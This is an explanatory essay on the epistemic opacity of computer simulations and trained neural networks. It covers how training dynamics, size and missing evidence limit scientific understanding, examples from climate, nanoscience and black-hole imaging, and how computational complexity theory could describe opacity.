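Boge and Grünke discuss networks that Baldi and colleagues trained to find signs of new particles in simulated collisions. The networks had five hidden layers (those between input and output) of 300 neurons each. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, 360,000 weights link the hidden layers. The number of paths from the first hidden layer to the last is 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion. As with branching programs, the larger number applies to tracing how information travels through the network, and not to a single calculation, which uses each weight once.

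Boge and Grünke think the way these networks are trained also makes them opaque, which they call opacity induced by the method. Scientists keep adjusting a simulation themselves, whereas a learning algorithm may adjust a network's weights over tens of thousands of rounds without anyone stepping in. Nobody can work out from the final weights how the algorithm arrived at them.

The lack of human reasons for individual weights distinguishes machine learning from simulation better than the lack of a visible history does. The final state of a simulation does not show its history either, and an engineer can save a model's weights after every update. But when a climate modeller changes the threshold for clouds, a colleague can ask why. A complete record of training would show how much each weight changed and which slope of the loss function caused the change, but it would not contain a scientist's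 reason for wanting that value.

One can also be ignorant of how the network learned or of what it learned. In later work, Boge calls these how-opacity and what-opacity. He and Grünke describe two experiments that show researchers can investigate them separately.

To study how neural networks learn, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small ones, with up to seven hidden layers, to sort 4,096 patterns of points on a sphere into two classes, starting from 50 different sets of random weights. During training they measured how many bits of information each layer carried about the input and about the correct answer. The layers first gained information about the answer, then lost information about the input over a much longer phase. The patterns could have stood for anything, so the experiment was informative only about learning itself. Saxe and colleagues later found that the loss of information about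 the input depends heavily on the activation function.

Chang and colleagues found out which physical quantities a neural network relied on without examining its training or its weights. The network picked out simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical heavy particle. They reweighted the data so that every value of the particle's reconstructed mass was equally common, which removed the information in that quantity. For one version of the particle, the network then did no better than chance. For another version, it still did better than chance until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which the collision products fly apart.

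However, Chang and colleagues knew which quantities to try because they had chosen the physics of the simulation. If a network picked out something unexpected in real data, nobody would have a complete list of quantities to try. Boge and Grünke speculate that even the demon might be unable to get from the network's output to the underlying physics. In that case, the demon would lack knowledge of the world, though it could still follow every step of the computation.

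### Which property of a network is responsible?

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard tests five of the many features that people blame for the opacity of deep networks. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say in general why it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say in general how its weights resulted from the training data.

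He takes a model that everyone considers transparent, adds one property and checks whether the model becomes opaque. He uses small decision trees, which are nested if-then rules, and small Naive Bayes classifiers, which weigh the evidence from each feature separately and then combine it.

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | very many parameters | yes | no |
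| Continuity | calculates with continuous values | no | no |
| Nonlinearity | outputs need not change in proportion to inputs | no | no |
| Instrumentality | internal variables have no defined meaning | no | no |
| Incrementality | learns from small batches of data in sequence | no | yes, unless the order is guaranteed not to matter |

Søgaard illustrates nonlinearity with two chained rules of a kind common in networks. If x is above 30, f is 3x + 4, and otherwise f is x. If f is above 15, the answer is 4f + 3, and otherwise it is x. A reader can work out that the answer is x for x up to 15, 4x + 3 for x above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for x above 30. Only a long chain of such rules would be too hard to work out, and Søgaard attributes that difficulty to size rather than nonlinearity.

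Size can make even a Naive Bayes classifier hard to understand. A person can accept that a film review counts as positive because eight favourable words outweigh four unfavourable ones, but a long enough review has more relevant words than anyone can keep in mind. Søgaard hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque.

The words "in general" in his definition are important because a model can be too large to grasp as a whole while its individual decisions can still be explained. For example, a balanced decision tree with about a million endpoints needs only 20 tests to classify any one case. A doctor could not keep the whole tree in mind, but she could easily see why it gave a particular patient a particular label.

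Because training is incremental, the order of the examples can change the result, even with a single weight. Suppose the network computes wx, with w starting at 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. One example has the input 2 and the correct answer 3, and another has the input 1 and the correct answer 1. With squared error, training on them in that order gives w = 1.24, and the reverse order gives 1.32. The two examples are therefore not enough to explain the final weight without the starting weight and the order.

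With a record of both updates, though, the explanation is easy, and Søgaard himself says that the training history is inaccessible only when nobody has kept it. For realistic networks, size again stops engineers from understanding the training history, even when they have kept a log. Søgaard estimates that a summary of training must cover at least m × n² interactions for n weights and m batches of data, which comes to 10¹⁸ for a million of each.

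### Training as a dynamical system

Stein and Raidl use the term "learning opacity" for the lack of understanding that remains even when nothing about training is hidden. Researchers can have the learning algorithm, the data, the settings and the source code, and therefore an exact description of how the weights change, but still not understand much of what happens. One example is benign overfitting, in which a network fits even the errors in its training data and yet predicts new cases well.

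They look for the causes of opacity by comparing training with complex systems in nature, such as populations and ecosystems. The weights correspond to the system's state, the training data to its environment, and the rule for updating the weights to the laws that govern it. They argue that training shares three properties with complex systems, each of which limits understanding in a different way.

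Training is sensitive to its starting point, and the probability distribution from which engineers draw the starting weights matters more than the exact weights. Certain distributions leave many neurons saturated, meaning their inputs fall where the activation function is almost flat. The slope of the loss is then close to zero for the weights involved, so they hardly change. Glorot and Bengio compared distributions that differed only in their parameters and found that the error on new examples could differ by up to 12 percentage points. Kaiming He and colleagues found a network that failed to learn with one distribution and succeeded with another.

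Stein and Raidl compare the 12 points with the 13.7 points by which the best systems improved between 2012 and 2017 on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The figures come from different tasks, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale. Stein and Raidl also admit that the 12 points count as sensitivity to small changes only if a different parameter in the distribution is a small change.

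In weather science, such sensitivity makes models hard to confirm. Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, so a bad forecast may be due to the measurements or to the model. Machine-learning researchers set the starting weights themselves, so they do not have this difficulty. According to Stein and Raidl, they lack pragmatic understanding, Lenhard's term for the ability to foresee the general character of an outcome without exact calculation and to control it. Engineers often have to guess a starting distribution and adjust it by trial and error.

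Feedback arises because each weight's next change depends on the current values of the others, which also keep changing. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, with an input of 1, a correct answer of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. If both weights are 0.5, the next step raises w₁ by 0.075. If w₂ is 0.1 instead, the step raises w₁ by only 0.019, although w₁ still starts at 0.5 and the example is the same. In a real network, millions of weights affect each other in this way.

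Stein and Raidl think feedback may be one reason researchers have no workable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop. Researchers therefore run experiments and generalise from the results, which exposes them to the usual problems of statistics. Herrmann and colleagues report that many experiments in the field favour the result their designers hoped for, that most measure only performance, and that important concepts lack clear definitions. Some findings have failed to replicate. These are failures of research practice, much like the programming failures that Newman blames for the opacity of simulations. Better experiments could correct many of them without changing the feedback.

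Training is also sensitive to its data, as it must be for a network to learn, but small changes can have surprising effects. Koh and Liang altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the resulting network classified 16 of 30 test images differently. The order of the training data matters in realistic networks as well. Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise shapes, starting with regular ones, such as squares and circles, and then switching to more varied rectangles and ellipses. How well the network later classified new shapes depended on when they switched.

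In biology, sensitivity to the environment makes explanations less general, because what holds in one setting may fail in another. Stein and Raidl do not know whether explanations of training have the same problem. They found no study that tests whether an explanation of a training phenomenon still works when the data change.

They conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of learning, not from limited access or limited cognitive ability. Removing the three properties would change how networks learn, so some opacity may be irreducible. They suspect that attempts to reduce it "might be a pipe dream", except by building interpretable systems from the start.

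Stein and Raidl's argument shows that the three properties will persist, but understanding can still improve. The logistic map remains sensitive to its starting value, for example, but its formula explains why. Similarly, Glorot and Bengio traced slow training to saturated neurons, so engineers can now watch for saturation. Stein and Raidl's findings also don't rule out limited minds as a cause of opacity. People need pragmatic understanding because, unlike the demon, they cannot calculate the exact effect of a given starting distribution. One promising approach, which Stein and Raidl suggest, is to look for larger-scale quantities that describe training more simply, as ecologists describe populations without following each animal.

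### More opaque, or opaque in a different way?

The number of steps gives no reason to think that machine learning is always more opaque than simulation. A person checking one multiplication per second could get through the 360,000 between the hidden layers of the particle-physics network in less than three working weeks. At the same rate, the atmospheric part of HadCM3's 400-year run would take her about 130,000 years. A single pass through the largest networks, which have trillions of weights, would take at least about as long. Training a network takes far more steps than the single pass that produces a label.

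Søgaard denies that neural networks are opaque in a unique way. Other learning algorithms are also large, learn incrementally and use variables without defined meanings. He even considers networks less opaque than people, because engineers can print every number in a network and nobody can do the same for a brain. For example, a doctor who has only seen sleep apnoea in patients with bushy eyebrows may diagnose it partly by the eyebrows without realising it.

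His test may miss what separates networks from simulations, however, because it adds one property at a time to a small model. A reader can work out what a few unnamed variables do, but she can't do this for every variable in a large model, so names are much more useful there. HadCM3 has an enormous number of variables, but a scientist can average the temperatures over the North Atlantic or follow the heat that the ocean carries north, because she knows which numbers are temperatures and which locations they describe. The variables in a trained network have no such labels. Søgaard answers that models with the same combination of properties can be transparent, but his clearest examples are small models.

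Machine learning is therefore opaque in a different way from simulations, and more opaque only to someone who needs to know what the parts of a model represent. In one respect, training is easier to study than the climate, because a researcher can study the learning process itself and repeat it with any change she likes. A climate scientist who understood HadCM3 would still have to check whether the real ocean behaves in the same way.

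## Can we learn why something happens in the world from a model we cannot follow?

In 1990 the physicist Uzi Landman and his colleagues simulated a nickel tip approaching a sheet of gold. At short distances, gold atoms jumped from the sheet to the tip. When the researchers pulled the tip back, the gold stretched into a wire only nanometres across. Landman said this amazed him, "because gold is not supposed to do this". Some years later, experiments with an atomic force microscope, which probes a surface with a very fine tip, confirmed the prediction.

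Landman learned something true about gold from a computation with too many steps to follow. It is harder to say whether he also learned why gold behaves this way.

### Understanding through control

Lenhard (2005), in *Surprised by a Nanowire*, uses this case to argue that opaque simulations can give scientists a practical kind of understanding. The laws governing the atoms were well known, but the equations are too hard to solve for so many atoms, so nobody could work out what the gold would do. Lenhard calls this a complexity barrier. Richard Feynman, following Paul Dirac, said that he understood an equation if he could tell what its solutions were like without solving it. The complexity barrier rules out this kind of understanding, but a scientist can still develop a feeling for the model by running it repeatedly. Lenhard thinks she can then control the phenomenon even though the model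 stays opaque.

In a later simulation by Landman's group, two surfaces slid past each other with a lubricant in the gap between them, which was only nanometres wide. The long lubricant molecules settled into ordered layers and acted more like a soft solid than a fluid, which increased friction. When the researchers made the width of the gap oscillate, the layers broke up and friction fell. Lenhard thinks such work produces a design rule that engineers can use, but he does not claim that the rule is a theoretical explanation.

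The lubricant case arguably provides some explanation as well as a design rule. The pictures show molecules leaving the gap and others entering it as the layers lose their order. Someone who has seen this knows at least part of why the oscillation helps, even without following any of the program's arithmetic. The researchers could draw these pictures because the program keeps track of where the molecules are.

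However, friction fell only in a simulated lubricant. Lenhard's example of giant magnetoresistance better shows control over real objects, since this effect led to much smaller hard disks within a few years of its discovery. According to a 2002 report for the US Department of Energy, density functional theory was the key to this rapid development. The method replaces a material's many interacting electrons with their average density. Scientists usually do not know the exact formula that the method requires, so they adjust its parameters in numerical experiments, but the disks still worked.

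Scientists can also feel that they understand something when they do not. J. D. Trout warns that people have had this satisfying feeling about explanations that explain very little by current standards. Jaakko Kuorikoski raised the same worry about simulations in 2011, and moving pictures of atoms could easily make the problem worse. A supporter of Lenhard can answer that control is easier to test than a feeling, since a scientist can write down what she expects before each run and an engineer can build the disk. But the first test only shows whether the scientist can predict what the model will do, and if the model is wrong about gold, she will be wrong too, and more confident.

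Lenhard recognises that simulations need checking against the world, as when aircraft engineers test a prototype. This is difficult in nanoscience, where Landman suggests that simulation is often the only way to explore what happens. Lenhard also accepts that explanations from theory are better, but he defends practical understanding as something scientists can have where such explanations may be out of reach.

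### Reliable results

Durán and Formanek base their trust in unsurveyable simulations on process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is such a process:

- verification and validation, which test the program against known solutions and against data;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether results survive changes to the model;
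- a history of successful and unsuccessful simulations;
- expert knowledge.

None of these requires anyone to follow the steps of the run.

The four sources can conflict. Landman's program applied well-tested laws and correctly predicted that gold would form wires, but physicists had not expected this. If their expectations count as expert knowledge, they were evidence against the prediction. Reliabilists need a way to weigh the sources in such cases, especially because scientists often use simulations to look for phenomena that nobody expects.

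Reliability alone does not provide understanding. A falling barometer reliably indicates a storm, so anyone who reads it can justifiably expect one, but she does not learn from it why the storm is coming. Reliability can, however, support an explanation that a scientist already has. The explanation of HadCM3's sea-level rise includes the claim that the program solves its equations well enough. If tests show that the program is reliable, the scientist can accept this claim without following the run. The rest of the explanation comes from the model's equations, and a barometer provides nothing comparable.

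### Is the missing evidence the real problem?

A trained network seems closer to the barometer, since nobody wrote equations about the world into it. But Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that even here, understanding is limited mainly by a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to capture, rather than by opacity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

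Even Schelling's simple model showed only how mild preferences could lead to segregation, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, not that real cities had become segregated this way. Limited evidence for that came some 20 years later, when W. A. V. Clark studied people's actual preferences. Getting this evidence did not require learning more about the model, and it would not have mattered whether Schelling had run it on a computer or with coins on a chessboard. Durán and Formanek point out that software engineers often hide such implementation details on purpose, so that people can use one part of a program without knowing how another works.

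Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. The first, Deep Patient, was trained on the medical records of over 700,000 people. Its developers tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 diseases, and it improved predictive accuracy by 15%. One of them admitted that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". The network did badly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy to predict. The researchers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of a patient's tests was little help in predicting who would develop it. This suggests that for other diseases the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. If so, some of its success comes from what doctors already suspected, and we can learn little from that about what causes the disease.

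Her second network identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so she thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each of two men, one gay and one straight, it correctly identified which was gay 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But they also noted that the network used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones. If the three networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding, something other than opacity must account for the difference.

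The comparison is good evidence that opacity is not the only obstacle, but it does not show that opacity is harmless. Evidence that moles and cancer are related supports the melanoma network only if the network responds to the mole and not to something else in the photograph. Sullivan mentions a network that was supposed to distinguish wolves from dogs but relied on snow in the background. Researchers can detect such mistakes with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Sullivan accepts that scientists need this kind of general knowledge of how a network works and denies only that they need the details.

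### What a network would have to contain

The melanoma network may help explain a doctor's decision, but it does not explain why the mole became cancerous. Boge doubts that networks of this kind explain such things. He regards them only as instruments for prediction, because their weights do not represent anything in the world. A physicist can work out how a mass on a spring would move with less friction by lowering the friction value in its equation, but she cannot use a network's weights this way.

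Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, largely agrees but thinks a network could still contain an explanation that nobody has found. He considers a scientist who has trained a network, run it and obtained a prediction p about the world. To understand why p is true, she needs to meet five conditions:

1. She has an explanation of p, which is an argument that leads to p, includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and leaves out irrelevant information.
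2. The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
3. She accepts it.
4. She can use it to make inferences, including the inferences about slightly different cases that Hills requires.
5. She is justified in accepting it.

He applies these conditions to networks that Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 to forecast the weather across the globe. They were only slightly less accurate than a leading conventional model, although their developers had used almost no scientific knowledge about the weather, and later networks have outperformed conventional models. The reasoning behind one of their forecasts looks like this:

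- At the start, temperature, pressure and other quantities have the values x.
- Their later values depend on the earlier ones in the way given by f, the function that the network computes.
- Therefore, they will later have the values y.

The second premise is the problem. A conventional weather simulation relies on the Navier–Stokes equations, laws of fluid flow that also explain the behaviour of very different systems. Perhaps f can also be broken down into laws or causes, but it may only summarise correlations in past weather. The scientist cannot make inferences from an explanation she cannot state, even if she trusts that the network contains one, much as she might trust that a friend knows where a party is without knowing the address herself.

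Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets, looked for a formula that matched its internal values and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. However, they had designed the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies and had assumed Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out". Recovering the law was still an achievement, but the researchers knew from the start what kind of explanation to look for.

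His argument also casts doubt on whether better evidence about the link would be enough. Scientists could have excellent evidence that a network tracks real correlations in the weather and still not know whether it contains an explanation. He does not think the number of steps is the problem either, since the programmers of a conventional simulation know which laws they put into it, however long it runs. For most networks, scientists lack a description of what the network does in terms of the phenomenon it models.

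Scientists rarely stop at one prediction, however, and Beisbart agrees that they can learn more by using a network in other ways. For example, they can compare many predictions to discover connections between aspects of the climate. This gives them objectual understanding, which is a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together. They can also use a network to look for information that later becomes part of an explanation. Beisbart and Sullivan therefore disagree less than they seem to. Sullivan is interested in what scientists can understand with the help of a network and other evidence, while Beisbart mainly asks whether the network itself provides the explanation.

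### Opaque methods and black holes

Astronomers who study black holes use opaque simulations and have begun to try machine learning. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026) examines the work of the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio telescopes around the world. Its two main targets are M87*, a giant black hole in another galaxy, and Sagittarius A*, the one at the centre of ours.

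The telescopes collect so little of the information needed for an image that many different images would fit the data. Imaging algorithms fill the gaps with general assumptions, for example that the image is smooth. To check that these assumptions do not determine the result, the astronomers use several algorithms and trust only the features that all of them produce. The results strongly favour a ring for both black holes. The astronomers don't trust the positions of bright spots on the ring, because these vary with the method.

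Astronomers can make these images without simulating black holes, but they need simulations to interpret them physically. To infer a black hole's mass, for instance, they use simulations of the hot, magnetised gas around it. For Sagittarius A*, they listed 11 observed facts that a simulation should reproduce, including the size of the source and how much its brightness varies. None of the standard simulations reproduced all 11. When the astronomers set aside the two facts about variability, two simulations consistently matched the other nine. They also ran simulations with less standard assumptions, such as a tilted disc of gas. Six of these passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the astronomers ran them for longer.

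A model can be wrong without being opaque. Doboszewski and Elder call these simulations opaque because scientists cannot tell which features account for a model's successes and failures, which is also Winsberg's reason for calling climate models opaque. A failure may come from incomplete physics, a wrong measurement, a test that the astronomers applied incorrectly, or the numerical methods. Only part of this difficulty comes from the computation. The demon imagined by Boge and Grünke could work out why the simulated brightness varies as it does, but it could not learn from the program whether the telescopes had measured the real variation correctly.

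Link uncertainty is also high here, since no simulation fits the observations, but it is hard to separate from opacity. Because astronomers cannot trace a mismatch to a particular assumption about the gas, they do not know what evidence would strengthen the link.

Machine learning is attractive to these astronomers mainly because they cannot analyse their data fast enough. The telescopes have typically observed for about a week a year, and the only image of Sagittarius A* uses data from 2017. A planned expansion would increase this to about three months a year and later allow observations all year round. The collaboration had not yet used machine learning in its official images when Doboszewski and Elder wrote, but researchers had proposed several methods, of which they discuss three:

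- R2D2, developed for another radio telescope, uses a series of deep networks to improve an image in stages. A person can look at the image after each stage but cannot see why a network changed it.
- α-DPI uses a network to estimate features such as the diameter of the ring, and then checks the estimates against the telescope data.
- PRIMO builds images from components that it learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes. It has produced an image of M87* that is about twice as sharp as the original.

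PRIMO does not use a deep network, so its algorithm is the least opaque of the three, yet Doboszewski and Elder worry about it the most. Any faults in the simulations could affect its images, especially for Sagittarius A*, which no simulation fully matches. PRIMO also uses a mass for M87* that comes partly from the collaboration's 2019 results, so its agreement with the earlier image is not independent confirmation. The other two methods do tasks that existing methods can also do, or could with some adaptation, so astronomers can compare the results.

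Doboszewski and Elder propose conditions under which scientists can trust an opaque method. Its training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and scientists should keep track of any biases their choices introduce. They should also test the method in a domain they have already explored by other means. If they want to use it beyond that domain, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

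An example from cosmology shows why the range of training data matters. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained a model that could use a single galaxy to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10%. The model failed on galaxies from a different simulation program, and the researchers could not easily tell why because it was opaque.

By these standards, opaque networks could help monitor M87* and Sagittarius A* at the resolution astronomers have already achieved. Astronomers cannot yet trust the extra detail in PRIMO's sharper image, because no independent method can check it. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that there is little reason to demand interpretable methods where scientists can establish reliability in these ways.

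Their example of a successful opaque method relied heavily on expert checks. Kruk and colleagues trained a network on asteroid trails that volunteers had found in Hubble Space Telescope images. The network then picked out 2,487 possible new trails, of which experts confirmed 1,701. An astronomer who had trusted the network alone would have had a poor list, because the experts did not confirm the other 786, nearly a third of the total. The experts could make the results trustworthy because people can recognise an asteroid trail by sight.

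The conclusion about black holes is also mainly about reliability. A fast, well-tested network might give astronomers accurate images of Sagittarius A* every year, but it would not explain why the source is steadier or more variable than a simulation predicts. Doboszewski and Elder do not suggest that it would, and they think astronomers should examine how the simulations work, even if they can use the machine-learning methods without doing the same for them.

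### What a scientist needs to know about the model

Someone who only wants to know what will happen does not need to see how a model works if she has good evidence that it is reliable. Practical understanding does not require seeing how the model works either, but it does require many runs and a way to check that what works in the model also works in the world. To learn how something could happen, she needs to know roughly how the model works, for example the rule in Schelling's model, but not the details of a run.

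A scientist may be able to identify a cause without looking inside the model. Knüsel and Baumberger discuss a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on data about global temperature and the factors that warm or cool the atmosphere. It reproduced the observed warming only when the input included human influences. Beisbart accepts that comparing results with and without an input can identify a partial cause, as long as the model tracks the real relationship and no omitted cause changes along with the input. Climate scientists' knowledge of the physics gives them independent reasons to believe that these conditions hold. They could not learn from the comparison alone how greenhouse gases warm the planet.

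To understand from the model itself why something happens, a scientist needs access to its workings. She has to know which laws, causes or mechanisms the model uses and be able to reason with them. The programmers of a simulation usually know the laws, but they may still need to find something like the layers of lubricant to see how those laws lead to the outcome. With a trained network, someone has to discover whether it uses any laws or causes. Finding out why a model fails can require even closer access, as the astronomers studying Sagittarius A* have found.

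## How could complexity theory describe opacity?

Opacity matters to scientists in practice because, according to Doboszewski and Elder, it is difficult to extract explanations or counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened under other conditions) from an opaque model. If someone can say exactly what she wants to know about a model, she may be able to use computational complexity theory to work out how hard it is to find out.

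### Problems and how they grow

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question, such as "Is this number prime?", and an instance is a particular case of it, such as "Is 91 prime?" An algorithm solves a problem only if it gives the right answer for every instance. The algorithm's running time is the number of basic steps it takes, and theorists study how this grows with n, the size of the instance. For a question about a number, n is usually the number of digits.

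In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson gives multiplication as an example. The method taught in schools multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. The fastest known method for the reverse task, splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors, takes about 2^(∛n) steps.

Theorists count an algorithm as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³, as opposed to exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. When n is 100, a computer running a billion steps per second does n² steps in 10 microseconds, but would need about 40 trillion years to do 2ⁿ steps. Faster hardware helps little when growth is exponential. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could solve instances about 32 times as large if the algorithm takes n² steps, but could increase n by only about 10 if it takes 2ⁿ steps.

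A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and intractable otherwise. This classification does not depend on details such as how the computer stores its data. But it can mislead, as in Aaronson's comparison of an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps with one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. When n is 100, the exponential algorithm needs about one step, while the polynomial one needs a number of steps with 20,001 digits. Such cases are rare, though, and polynomial algorithms have usually turned out to be the practical ones.

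An algorithm's running time normally means its worst-case time, which is the time it needs for the hardest instance of each size. Anyone can find a factor of an even number immediately, but this does not make factoring easy. No algorithm is fast on all instances of an intractable problem, though some algorithm may be fast on most of them.

### Five questions about a lamp

Suppose a lamp is connected to n switches through "and", "or" and "not" gates, and its owner has the complete wiring diagram. Nothing about the lamp is hidden from her, but some questions about it are still much harder to answer than others.

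| Class | What belongs to it | Question about the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| P | yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time | Is the lamp on with the switches as they are now? |
| NP | problems where every "yes" has a proof that one can check in polynomial time | Does any setting of the switches turn the lamp on? |
| coNP | problems where every "no" has such a proof | Is the lamp on at every setting? |
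| Σ₂ᵖ | problems where "yes" means that some choice passes a quick check whatever anyone else chooses | Can she set the red switches so that the lamp is on however anyone sets the blue ones? |
| #P | problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem | How many settings turn the lamp on? |

She can answer the question in P by following the signals through the gates once. For the question in NP, a friend who knows a setting that lights the lamp can prove that the answer is yes by showing it to her. Without help, she may have to try all 2ⁿ settings. For the coNP question, a single setting that leaves the lamp off proves that the answer is no.

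The Σ₂ᵖ question seems even harder. If the friend told her how to set the red switches, she would still have to check that the lamp stays on for every setting of the blue ones. This question resembles the search for a sufficient reason, which is a set of input features that guarantees a network's decision whatever the other features are.

### Reductions and hardness

Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction converts every instance of one problem into an instance of another in polynomial time, so that the answer to the new instance also answers the original.

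Suppose the host of a party wants to know whether some k of her n guests all know each other. This is the clique problem. She could list every pair of strangers and ask whether she can break up all these pairs by sending n − k guests home, which is the vertex cover problem. The two questions have the same answer, because sending guests home breaks up every pair of strangers exactly when the guests who stay all know each other. A fast algorithm for vertex cover would therefore also solve the clique problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, use such reductions from both problems to prove results about neural networks.

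A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The two party problems and the lamp question in NP are NP-complete. If anyone found a polynomial algorithm for one NP-complete problem, every problem in NP would be tractable. The lamp questions for coNP, Σ₂ᵖ and #P are likewise complete for their own classes.

The party problems differ when the host is interested in small numbers. Suppose she is willing to send home at most 10 of 100 guests. She picks any two strangers, knows that one of them must leave, and considers both possibilities. In each case she repeats this with another pair of strangers among the remaining guests. After ten departures she has at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases to consider, whereas there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten guests out of 100. The limit would still be 1,024 with a thousand guests.

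Problems like this are fixed-parameter tractable. An algorithm can solve them in time f(k) · nᶜ, where k is the chosen parameter (here, the number of departures), c is a constant, and f may grow very fast with k but does not depend on n. Nobody knows a comparable method for finding ten guests who all know each other. The clique problem is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the size of the group, which theorists take as strong evidence that no such method exists. The reduction to vertex cover does not help, because keeping 10 guests out of 100 means sending 90 home, and the algorithm may then have to check up to 2⁹⁰ cases.

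### What theorists have proved

Theorists have proved that the clique problem is NP-hard, but to conclude that it has no polynomial-time algorithm, they have to assume that P and NP are different classes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes this assumption as a conjecture that many consider the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that it is true. He adds that they have partly explained why it is so hard to prove, by showing that several large families of proof techniques cannot succeed.

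The same assumption implies that coNP-hard, Σ₂ᵖ-hard and #P-hard problems are intractable, since a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. Concluding that Σ₂ᵖ contains harder problems than NP does requires the further assumption that NP and coNP differ. Claims based on W[1]-hardness require the assumption that W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. That assumption implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse.

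Some limits hold without this assumption. In *Mathematical Explanation in Computer Science*, Curtis-Trudel (2023) mentions problems that provably take exponential time to solve, but mainly discusses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it, even with unlimited time and memory.

### A number we know and a number we can only describe

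Durán and Formanek introduce opacity by comparing it with infinity. No person can be acquainted with every natural number, and they think computational methods exceed human abilities in a similar way. A simulation, however, takes a finite number of steps. Aaronson argues that the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth is often more useful to philosophers than the distinction between finite and infinite. The finite-infinite distinction does not capture differences that matter, such as that between finding a solution and checking one. Small differences in running time depend too much on technology.

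One of his examples comes from a 1956 letter in which Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann how long a machine would need to decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. The task is finite. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, the machine could search all 2ⁿ strings, but for n = 1,000 the stars would burn out long before it finished. Gödel saw that if a machine could decide this in about n or n² steps, it could replace the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms.

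Another example is what it means to know a number. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. "The first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" also describes exactly one number, and a program could eventually find it, but nobody would say that we know it. Aaronson suggests the difference is that we have an algorithm that produces the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in a number of steps proportional to how many digits there are, but we know of no similarly efficient algorithm that provably finds the next prime.

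A similar difference exists in what a climate scientist can find out from HadCM3. The program and a new cloud rule together determine a sea-level rise, which she can find by running the program again with that rule. There may also be exactly one smallest change to the model that gives a rise of 0.32 metres, but she may have no practical way to find it, even though the program contains all the information she needs.

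### Four quantities

People who call a model too complex to understand could mean any of several quantities. They could also mean complexity in the sense of complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, which Stein and Raidl use to explain why training is hard to understand. Complexity science is a separate field from computational complexity theory.

Humphreys was concerned with the number of steps in a run. In a climate model, this number is roughly proportional to the number of grid points times the number of time steps. If modellers halve the grid spacing in all three dimensions and halve the time step, the work increases sixteenfold, but this growth is only polynomial. Running the climate model HadCM3 is therefore tractable by the standards of complexity theory, even though no person could survey the computation.

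A long run is not necessarily hard to search for errors either. Cyrille Imbert, in a chapter of Magnani and Bertolotti's *Handbook of Model-Based Science*, observes that a person may be able to inspect any single step of a computation even if she could never inspect the whole. She can sometimes find a fault by repeatedly halving the part of the run that must contain it. If the fault leaves a recognisable trace in every later state, 23 checks can locate it among the 7,008,000 atmospheric steps of HadCM3's 400-year run.

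Predicting the outcome without the run can take much less computation than the run itself. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million takes 999,999 additions, but the formula N(N + 1)/2 gives the same total in three operations. Imbert considers this kind of opacity partly contingent, because it stems from human limitations. He thinks it may also be partly intrinsic if the computation is irreducible, which roughly means that it has no such shortcut.

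An explanatory query is a precisely stated question about a model whose answer serves as an explanation. Answering it can take an enormous amount of computation even when each run of the model is short. The owner of a lamp with 100 switches can see at once whether the lamp is on, but she may need up to 2¹⁰⁰ trials to learn whether any setting would turn it on. Some philosophers use "tractable" only to describe whether a model can feasibly be run. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes John Zerilli's distinction between tractable models, which a computer can run, and fathomable models, whose overall logic a person can grasp. Every working network is tractable in Zerilli's sense, but some explanatory queries about it may be intractable in the complexity theorist's sense.

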